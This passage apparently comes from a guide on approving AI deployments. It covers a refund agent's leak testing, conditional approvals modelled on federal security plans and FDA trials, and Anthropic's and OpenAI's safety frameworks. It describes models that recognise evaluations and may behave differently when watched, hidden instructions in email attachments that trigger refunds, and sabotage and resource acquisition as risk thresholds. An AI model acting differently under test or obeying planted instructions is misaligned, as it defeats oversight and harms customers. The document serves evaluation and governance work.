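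A failure rate measured on deliberately difficult prompts is a poor forecast of the failure rate in service. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared such prompts with simulated ordinary traffic as ways of predicting how often a new model would misbehave in use. In 13 categories of behaviour where the rate changed a lot, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while the difficult prompts did so seven times, about as often as chance. Thirteen categories is a small sample, and difficult prompts are still useful because ordinary traffic contains few attacks.

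Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, a fraudster who sends 1,000 attachments has a 63 percent chance of at least one leak. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. It considers a task with four steps and ten failed attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. An approver therefore needs to know how many attempts the system will face after launch and what carries over from one to the next.

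Repeating a test until the system passes also undermines the threshold. An agent with a true leak rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing the 2,995-run test. If the team runs the whole test ten times, the chance of at least one pass rises to 40 percent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own error calculation. Retesting after a real repair is legitimate, but if the team retests after each of ten repairs and none lowers the leak rate, the chance of at least one pass is still 40 percent. The decision record should list every attempt, including the failed ones.

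After a repair, the insurer also needs new test cases, because engineers may have fixed only the attachments that failed. Public benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions, have a similar weakness. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, the model may score well by recalling the answers. More runs on the same questions won't reveal this. A threshold is better based on private test cases that neither the model's developer nor the insurer's engineers have seen.

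#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In all three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all of them, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the model's internal activity.

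Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But Li and colleagues point to experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness. A model might behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it thinks the victims are fictional.

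Some developers and evaluators already discount results for this reason. The AI company Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage of the company's report quoted by Willison (2025). In June 2026, Anthropic described test awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized", so searching the model's written reasoning for such remarks will miss some cases. The publication Transformer reported a similar problem in outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

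A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and nobody has shown how much an approver should correct the results for this. A sensible response is to make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from real emails with the personal details changed. Running more of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested. Testing also cannot cover changes made after it ends, such as a supplier's update to the model.

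### When delay pays

More testing usually means a later launch. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$q \times d \times H > C$$

where $q$ is the chance that a serious flaw remains, $d$ is the chance that the extra tests would find it, $H$ is the harm that finding it would avoid, and $C$ is the cost of waiting, including the tests.

Take the repaired agent with its 400 clean tests. Suppose that before those tests, the reviewers thought there was a 30 percent chance that the repair had failed and left the leak rate at 1 in 200. A failed repair would pass 400 tests about 13.5 percent of the time, and a successful one, assuming it stops the leaks completely, would always pass. The chance that the repair failed is now

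$$q = \frac{0.30 \times 0.135}{0.30 \times 0.135 + 0.70 \times 1} \approx 0.055$$

Each week of delay costs the insurer 20,000 dollars, because staff must keep answering the emails. If the flaw remains, the insurer expects a breach costing 1.5 million dollars before anyone notices and switches the agent off. It could run another 2,595 tests to reach 2,995, which would take two weeks and cost 10,000 dollars, or it could run 600 more in three working days.

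| Extra tests | Cost of waiting and testing | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 600 | $14,000 | 95% | $78,000 | $64,000 |
| 2,595 | $50,000 | over 99% | $82,000 | $32,000 |

Both delays are worthwhile, but the short one is the better choice because the first few hundred tests would almost certainly expose a leak rate of 1 in 200. This comparison depends on which flaws the insurer considers plausible. If the repair only partly worked, leaving a rate of 1 in 1,500, 600 more tests would miss the leak about two times in three, which strengthens the case for the longer test.

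The inputs are guesses, so it helps to check which of them would change the decision. The two-week delay breaks even with launching at once if a breach would cost about 920,000 dollars. If the test attachments are so unlike real ones that even the long test has only a 50 percent chance of exposing the flaw, that delay is no longer worth its cost, and the insurer would do better to spend the money on more realistic tests. The harm also depends on how quickly someone can stop it, so the same chance of a flaw justifies a much longer wait before an irreversible launch, such as publishing a model's weights.

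The insurer could also launch the agent with attachments switched off and keep testing. If attachments account for a fifth of the savings it expects from the agent, two weeks of waiting and testing would then cost 18,000 dollars instead of 50,000.

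## How does a conditional approval work, and are its conditions met?

If the insurer launches its refund agent with attachments switched off, someone will soon ask to switch them back on. The approval should state what must happen before then and who will check that it has happened. Otherwise the limit will last only as long as the people running the agent remember the reason for it.

### Three kinds of condition

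Some conditions are tasks due before launch. The approver has agreed in principle, but the system stays off until someone confirms that the work is done. For example, the insurer might require its staff to rehearse a rollback, which here means switching the agent off and answering the mailbox themselves. Such conditions are fairly easy to enforce, because the people who want the launch can't have it until they finish the work.

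Other conditions limit what the system may do while a flaw remains. For example, switching off attachments protects customers from the first day, even if the engineers never repair the filter meant to catch malicious files. The danger is that someone lifts the limit too early. A staged release, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, is a series of such limits.

Tasks due after launch carry more risk, because customers use the system while the work is unfinished. The insurer has one such task, to complete the agent's audit log within 30 days. Its payment system already records every refund, and the log would add the email the agent read, the model version and the steps that led to the payment. Not having the log would make a wrong refund slower to investigate but wouldn't cause one. If the unfinished log meant that the launch failed a blocking criterion, the insurer would need a waiver instead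 of a conditional approval.

### What makes a condition enforceable

US government agencies have long tracked promised security repairs in a document called a plan of action and milestones. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026) summarises the procedure at the US Department of Agriculture. Staff record the weakness, name the people responsible, rate the risk, estimate the cost, and set milestones and a completion date. Before they close the plan, they must supply evidence and confirm that every milestone is complete. Reviewers check closed plans each month and reopen any with too little evidence.

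A launch condition needs much the same parts. A ticket number links the approval to an item in the engineers' work list, so nobody has to remember a promise made in a meeting. The owner should be one person with the staff and money to do the work. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Plans of Action and Milestones* (2025) criticised the US Social Security Administration for not requiring staff to fill in the funding page in its tracking software, which left the agency unable to tell what its promised repairs would cost.

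The evidence should show that the flaw is gone, and someone other than the owner should check it. The due date has to be an actual date, because a promise without one can never be overdue. A template letter from the IRS, the US tax agency, instead has the signer promise to resolve risks "in a timely manner" and report progress every quarter.

The due date is when the owner must hand over the finished work, and expiry is when the permission that depends on that work ends. The permission should expire rather than the limit, because if the ban on attachments lapsed after 90 days, the agent would start reading them by default, even if nobody had repaired the filter.

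The last part is an automatic consequence. The agent needs a digital key to issue refunds, and the insurer can set that key to expire on a given date. If nobody acts, the agent can no longer issue refunds. Under a rule that "management will consider suspension", the agent would keep paying until someone called a meeting.

Suppose the agent is due to launch on 1 March. The conditions could look like this, with people's names in place of the job titles:

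| | Rehearse rollback | Keep attachments off | Complete the audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | REF-101 | REF-102 | REF-103 |
| Kind | Task before launch | Limit while a flaw remains | Task after launch |
| Owner | Head of the customer-service team | Lead engineer for the agent | Head of data systems |
| Evidence | Staff switch the agent off and take over the mailbox within 15 minutes | The repaired filter passes 2,995 new attachment tests with no leak and no refund triggered by a hidden instruction | Investigators trace 50 randomly chosen refunds back to the emails behind them |
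| Verifier | Operational risk manager | Security tester who did not work on the filter | Head of fraud investigation |
| Due | 28 February | 16 May | 24 March |
| Expiry | 30 May, with a new rehearsal before any renewal | 30 May, when permission to run without attachments ends unless the approver renews it | 31 March, when permission to run without the log ends |
| If missed | The agent does not launch | Attachments stay off | The refund key stops working and staff take back the mailbox |

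The audit log is due a week before its expiry so the verifier has time to check it. A failed check on 31 March has the same effect as a missed deadline.

At the savings assumed earlier, suspending the limited version would cost the insurer 16,000 dollars a week. If the log is nearly finished on 31 March, the executive in charge will want an extension, and a short one may be reasonable. But the approver should grant it in writing, with a reason and a new expiry date, and keep the original date in the record. A milder consequence, such as having staff approve every refund by hand until the log works, may be easier to carry out. An insurer that would never suspend the agent should choose a consequence it is willing to apply.

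### Authorisation with conditions

In the US government's system, a conditional approval is an ordinary "authorization to operate" with conditions in its terms. Under NIST's framework, the official who grants it can restrict the number of users, the hours of use or the functions available, or require closer monitoring. The official can also approve a short period of live testing before all the safeguards are in place. The plan of action and milestones lists the unfinished tasks, with a recommendation on whether to complete each before or after authorisation.

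The official is supposed to keep checking that the system's owner follows the terms, and can bring forward the end date or withdraw the authorisation if the owner breaks them. Only the end date takes effect without a further decision. Agencies can replace it with "ongoing authorization", in which officials review the risk at set intervals using continuous monitoring. This avoids a large review every few years, but the authorisation no longer expires automatically.

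*Audit of the Information Technology Security Controls* (2026), by the Office of the Inspector General at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes a conditional approval. OPM, which manages the federal workforce, uses a cloud service called FOIAXpress to handle requests for government records. In September 2022 it gave the service an ongoing authorisation, on condition that staff kept working through open security tasks, with reasonable completion dates, and submitted monitoring records. OPM's rules do not require staff to finish such tasks before authorisation, though the approver may insist on it. If staff cannot fix a weakness, the agency may formally accept the risk.

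The auditors found that the list of tasks was up to date and complete, and that every safeguard they tested was adequate. Their one criticism was that a new approver had taken over and had not signed the authorisation. The signature matters because someone has to decide what happens when a task is late, and a new approver may not know which risks the previous one accepted. For the same reason, the insurer should have any new approver sign the open conditions.

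Banks have a similar arrangement for the models they use to price loans or detect fraud. Specialists who didn't build the model validate it, and management can approve it subject to their findings. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, applies the idea to AI systems. An application built on a language model may not pass every test, but developers must fix and retest all critical and high-priority problems before the bank accepts it. The business owner and others, such as the head of risk, then sign off, acknowledging any risks or limitations the bank has accepted. The guidance doesn't set owners or due dates for the remaining lesser problems, so a bank following only this guidance could record them and never fix them.

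### Deployment states

The outcome of a launch decision can also change later. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, published in May, proposes that every high-stakes AI system should always be in one of five states:

| State | Condition of the system | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Stable enough to use | Ordinary monitoring |
| Restricted | Moderately unstable or sensitive to its settings | Limits on use and closer oversight |
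| Reassessment Required | Too uncertain to continue without review | New assessment and a review of repairs |
| Escalated Governance | Significantly unstable | Intervention at a higher level, with restrictions |
| Blocked Deployment | Unsafe or poorly controlled | No use until the system is stable |

"Restricted" corresponds to a conditional approval with limits, and "Reassessment Required" is close to a hold. Elsewhere the paper lists "Conditional Deployment" and "Restricted Deployment" as two of six separate states, but it doesn't explain the difference. An organisation that adopted the scheme would have to define the difference first, since a team needs to know whether it must stay within a limit or complete a task.

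Alsayed measures progress with an assurance score, $S$:

$$S = w_1(1-D) + w_2(1-P) + w_3(1-N) + w_4(1-C)$$

$D$ is the extent to which different measures of fairness disagree about the system. $P$ and $N$ are the gaps between demographic groups in false positives and false negatives. $C$ is how sharply the disagreement changes when someone adjusts the system's decision threshold. The four weights, $w_1$ to $w_4$, add up to 1. The change in the score after a repair measures "remediation progression".

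Alsayed tested the framework on facial recognition. As the decision threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.90, the system moved through all five states, from "Blocked" to "Deployable". An approval for a system like this should specify the threshold, because changing it could undo the approval.

The results for repairs are less convincing. Retraining with demographic groups balanced in the training data narrowed the gaps between groups and moved the system from "Escalated Governance" to "Restricted". Another retraining method lowered accuracy from 78 to 75 percent, left the false-positive gap unchanged and slightly widened the false-negative gap. The system still moved to a milder state, "Reassessment Required", because its score rose from 0.48 to 0.52. The published scores are also inconsistent with the formula, since no set of positive weights produces all three. A condition is safer if it specifies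 the flaw and the test that will show it is gone. The framework also has no owners or due dates for repairs, so the insurer could learn from it that its agent is restricted, but not who must act by when.

### Do agencies finish their security tasks?

Recent audits of federal plans have found missing dates and late fixes. The USDA Office of Inspector General reviewed the Agriculture Department's plans from October 2023 to May 2025 and found that staff had not recorded required completion dates and milestones or fixed weaknesses promptly. The department's technology office cited a lack of resources, but it had not set up interim measures. The SSA Office of the Inspector General examined 30 open and 30 closed plans and found problems in how staff created, updated and closed them. Both inspectors general withheld the details for security reasons, so readers can't tell how common or serious the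 failures were.

The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) reports that OPM's own monitoring had found more than 740 security requirements that 35 of its systems did not fully meet, but OPM had only 208 open plans. One plan can cover several requirements, but the auditors still concluded that OPM had not consistently made plans for the risks it had found. OPM replied that it now tracks only significant findings, to reduce paperwork. Three systems had weaknesses in how they encrypted data sent over networks, and nobody had updated the estimated completion dates in their plans after those dates passed. One system's plan had been open since the 2022 fiscal year.

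The same audit covers event logging, a task much like the refund agent's audit log. In August 2021, the White House budget office gave agencies a year to set up basic event logging on their systems. When the auditors checked OPM in 2025, 19 of the 55 systems they examined still did not meet the requirement. They recommended that OPM finish the work, but did not recommend suspending the systems. OPM objected that the auditors had counted one problem twice, and said it was following a phased plan that would run through the end of the 2026 fiscal year. Phasing may be sensible for a large agency, but the original deadline carried no consequence, and OPM missed it.

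The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2011) found that the department had missed the approved deadlines for fixing more than a third of about 4,700 tracked weaknesses. Two years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2013) counted more than 6,700 open plans for fixing weaknesses. About 37 percent had no planned start date, and almost 65 percent had no cost estimate.

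Other figures are less directly relevant. FreightWaves' *Sensitive DOT documents found vulnerable to hackers* reports that a later audit found the Federal Highway Administration had left 80 percent of 541 critical vulnerabilities unfixed after 30 days. For 1,366 high-severity vulnerabilities, the share was 91 percent. These deadlines were for routine repairs, not conditions of a launch. MeriTalk reports that the Energy Department had closed 19 of 63 earlier cybersecurity recommendations, or 30 percent, by the time of a fiscal 2024 evaluation. Such recommendations can take more than a year to carry out, so the open ones weren't necessarily late.

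The Department of Veterans Affairs says it cut the number of plans more than a year old by 93 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FedScoop. This suggests that an agency can shrink its backlog quickly if it makes doing so a priority. However, an agency can close a plan by accepting the risk instead of repairing the flaw, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

Federal security tasks resemble AI launch conditions in that both are engineering jobs with owners and dates, and both compete with other work for the same staff. But many of the federal tasks concern old systems that an agency can't switch off without stopping a public service, and auditors often found the weaknesses long after the original approval. A company with a new AI agent and a rehearsed rollback should find it easier to enforce a deadline. The government record isn't a reliable guide to how often such a company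 would meet its conditions, but it suggests that a promise to finish later is weak protection by itself.

### Confirmatory trials for new drugs

Drug regulation has a clearer record, because the conditions and deadlines are public. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate measure. For a cancer drug, this might be tumour shrinkage, which is reasonably likely to predict longer life but doesn't prove it. In return, the company agrees to run a confirmatory trial by a set date.

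Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, compared those dates with the trials' actual progress. They identified 177 required trials for approvals granted between January 2012 and July 2021. Companies had a median of 3.5 years to complete them. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were either complete or due, and 54 of those were late. For 27 of the late trials, the company had since met the requirement or the FDA had dropped it, typically a year after the deadline. For another three, the company had withdrawn the drug for that use. The other 24 were still unfinished, and half of them were at least 1.8 years overdue. Among cancer trials, 39 of 84 were late, compared with 15 of 16 for other diseases.

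The record looks much better when the count includes drugs whose trials aren't due yet and leaves out trials that companies finished late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that a third of drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished trials. BioPharma Dive reported that a third of those were past their original completion date. Counted this way, only about one drug in nine was overdue. To learn whether its own teams meet their conditions, an organisation should count only conditions whose dates have arrived, including those that teams met late.

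Revised dates can also hide delay. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* is more favourable to the programme. It examined 30 approvals that had waited more than 3.2 years for confirmation and classed 22 of them (73 percent) as on time, but 12 of those were on time only by revised milestones. By the original dates, 10 of the 30 (33 percent) were on time. Some revisions were probably justified, since trials run into unforeseen problems, but if a record shows only the latest date, readers can't tell whether a team planned well or obtained an extension.

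*Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* looked at approvals from 2009 to 2018 and found that the confirmatory trials did not last much longer than the trials behind the original approvals. It suggests that long reporting deadlines may not be justified, though it could not account for difficulties in recruiting patients.

Companies can also finish a trial without settling the original doubt. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. For 23 of them (61 percent), every confirmatory trial again relied on surrogate measures. A surrogate is sometimes the only practical option, but a trial that relies on one adds less evidence than a trial that measures survival.

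Even a failed trial seldom led to withdrawal. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers approvals for diseases other than cancer from 1992 to 2018. Companies had not fulfilled 17 of 86 trial requirements. Nine trials, covering eight approved drug uses, failed to confirm a benefit. Only one of those uses ended because of the failed trial, and that took 11 years and 4 months. Three others gained regular approval because different trials succeeded, so a failed trial didn't always mean the drug was useless.

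Starting the work before approval may help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies completed confirmatory trials sooner if they had begun them before accelerated approval. A trial already running has passed its early obstacles, and the regulator can see that the company is serious. But part of the difference is the head start, and companies may begin the easier trials first. A law passed at the end of 2022 gave the FDA more power to require that trials start before approval. It also requires progress reports every six months and clarifies the procedure for withdrawing a drug. Deshmukh and colleagues, whose data end before these changes, had noted that companies faced few consequences for delay.

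The drug record is closer than the security record to a conditional launch, because a company gets permission to sell first and supplies the missing evidence afterwards. However, a clinical trial takes years and depends on recruiting patients, while the refund agent's audit log takes weeks and needs only the insurer's own staff, so it would be wrong to predict from the drug record that 54 percent of AI conditions will be late. The comparison fits better when a developer releases a model and promises to study its long-term effects on users, since that also takes time and the developer earns money in the meantime.

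Removal also differs, because the FDA has to take a drug away from patients who may believe it works, while the insurer can switch off its agent and have staff answer the mailbox if it has kept enough of them. If the insurer dismisses those staff in the first week, its own condition will be much harder to enforce.

### Is a conditional approval a soft yes?

Critics see conditional approval as a way to say yes while appearing cautious, because the launch goes ahead and those who objected get only a promise. Once customers depend on the system and managers have counted the savings, the approver has to justify stopping it.

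The drug programme offers some support for this view. In January 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General reported on 24 drugs with accelerated approval and raised concerns about three, which the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. Two are no longer on the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. Pharmacy Times (2025) quotes the report's judgment that the FDA's main protection, the confirmatory trial, "has been limited in execution". The three cases suggest that a condition is a poor answer to a serious objection, but not that conditional approval usually overrides the experts, since the report raised no such concerns about the other 21 drugs.

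Defenders of conditional approval reply that most systems launch with some known flaws, and a plain yes or no doesn't remove them. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", an approver will often choose "yes", and the flaws will stay on an engineer's private list. A conditional approval at least puts them in front of the person who accepts the risk. With OPM's FOIAXpress service, for example, auditors could check every known weakness against a plan. Refusing approval can also delay benefits. Some drugs approved early did turn out to prolong life, and patients would otherwise have waited years for them.

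Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different conditions. The criticism is weak against a limit like switching attachments off, because the insurer really is launching a more limited and safer agent. It is also weak against a task that must be finished before launch. It is much stronger against tasks due after launch, particularly if missing the deadline only leads to another meeting. An approver considering such a task could ask whether the launch would still be acceptable if the work took twice as long as promised. If not, the team should finish the work before launch.

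Keeping these tasks few also helps, because each one adds a deadline that the team could miss. The reviewer who raised an objection is often a good person to verify the fix, because they have the least reason to accept a weak one.

An organisation can check from its own records whether it enforces its conditions. If teams have missed several deadlines and the organisation has never suspended or restricted a system, the next team given 30 days to meet a condition will reasonably treat the deadline as optional.

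## Who decides at the frontier AI companies, and by what published rules?

The insurer can switch off its own refund agent, but the company that trained the underlying model decides whether to release it, largely under rules it wrote itself. Anthropic published the first such rules in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI. These safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and the better ones name the people who may approve a release. They cover only the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a model could meet every requirement and still flatter its users or invent court cases.

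### OpenAI

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out who approves what. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of the approval process.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score isn't proof, so OpenAI also weighs slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts and outside evaluations. The final judgment is "holistic". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because nobody could rule it out.

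Staff then write two reports, according to passages of the Preparedness Framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Capabilities Report gives the test results, and the Safeguards Report describes the planned protections. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews this material, estimates the residual risk and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and can go against the group's advice or decide without involving the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

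The power to reverse a decision is the strongest in this chain, but it comes last. Under the quoted rules, the committee may look into any launch, but no launch needs its approval. If the directors learned of a dispute a month after release, reversing the decision would mean withdrawing a product that customers already use, and they could not recall a model whose weights were public.

The newer framework adds a written explanation of why OpenAI considers the residual risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Staff could use those conditions to decide when to reopen the decision after launch, though the framework doesn't assign anyone to watch for each one.

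### Anthropic

At Anthropic, approval rests with two people. Version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The policy centres on the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to assess the catastrophic risks of its models.

Internal specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. After approving the report, they send it, their decision and the colleagues' criticisms to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

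Ordinarily, then, the board and the Trust are told about a decision that others have made. They must approve the report themselves only if a marginal-risk argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

Approving a Risk Report is different from approving a launch, because Anthropic can release several models between reports. It must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but no rule requires each launch to go to the board. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's sign-off for models above a certain level of capability, which they consider a fairly easy way to increase accountability.

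Anthropic can publish its analysis of a model after deployment if only its own staff use the model. It has 30 days to publish once it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. An unreleased model can still do harm, since it may write the company's code and help train its successors. OpenAI has a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, notes that outside testing at OpenAI finished only after a period of broad internal use.

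Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 29 April 2026, expanded the Trust's role. According to Anthropic's update log, the Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, the choice of reviewers needs its approval, and the company must brief it regularly. None of this lets the Trust stop a launch, although a critical review would make one harder to defend.

The board's independence depends partly on who elects it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in October. Four were for directors elected by the Trust, but one of those four was vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive's side would have won. That includes a vote on a report that relied on marginal risk, although the Trust would also have had to approve such a report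 separately.

Anthropic's 26 October securities filing for a planned public share sale proposed a new structure. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the seven founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, while the Trust would elect most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust can check the chief executive only as long as those two groups allow it. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) worried that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to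 society.

### What the rules demand at a capability threshold

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it believes every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's current protections, known as ASL-3, include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, security measures and a continuing search for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

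| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models that replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument, but for well-funded groups too |
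| Models with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor them | A strong argument that the models won't commit such sabotage |
| Models that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and better attacks on its own safeguards | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

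The recommendations would work as blocking criteria, since under them a developer without a strong argument should not proceed. Anthropic's own plan is much weaker at the last two thresholds. There it consists mainly of research, monitoring and reports, and a company could do all of that and still launch a model it considered dangerous.

Anthropic accepts a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models beyond the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy imposes no such duty in a close race against careless competitors, when the pressure to launch would be greatest.

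Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report.

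People could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold had been met, even though it included a number. The consequences of meeting it are also unclear. Anthropic based its determination on future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold even though none of its models has. Some duties, such as getting an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply only once the report covers a model that has met it. The duty to delay when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that the company will "imminently" develop.

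OpenAI's rule looks stricter. The company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't specify how much risk OpenAI would accept. It sorts capabilities into three tiers, without specifying which safeguards each tier requires. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the top tier if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

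The Preparedness Framework is more definite in places. In it, OpenAI commits to halting development at the highest level, "Critical", but only lists possible safeguards for the level below. The newer document defines severe harm as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, while the older one defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

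### Why Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause

Anthropic's rules used to be closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026.

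The promise always had an exception. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, who trace this history, point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors were careless. Under version 3, it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Version 3 did not change Anthropic's existing protections.

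Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main reason for dropping the promise was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

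A further reason was that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive to convince itself that it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The insurer's team has the same incentive when it argues that a first name isn't customer data. The strictest security standards also aren't currently achievable, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite.

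Anthropic replaced the promise with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It must acknowledge in the reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and honour it, but fall behind as a result. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to describe the added risk as small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, which is the option they prefer. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover internal models.

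Their concerns are substantial, though. The change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning, and reporting that the risk is too high while justifying the release will not have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses most of what to redact.

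Critics reject the trade. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's index urges the company to reverse it. The index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Williams and Freund feared this would happen, but the index doesn't establish that the other companies were following Anthropic's example.

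The argument from honesty is a good one, because a promise with a wide exception gives outsiders false confidence. Critics of Version 3 also undervalue its waiver with named approvers, which in effect replaces a blocking criterion that was easy to avoid. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and wants to proceed mainly because its own share of that risk is small, it needs approval from both the board and the Trust, and it must explain the decision in its Risk Report.

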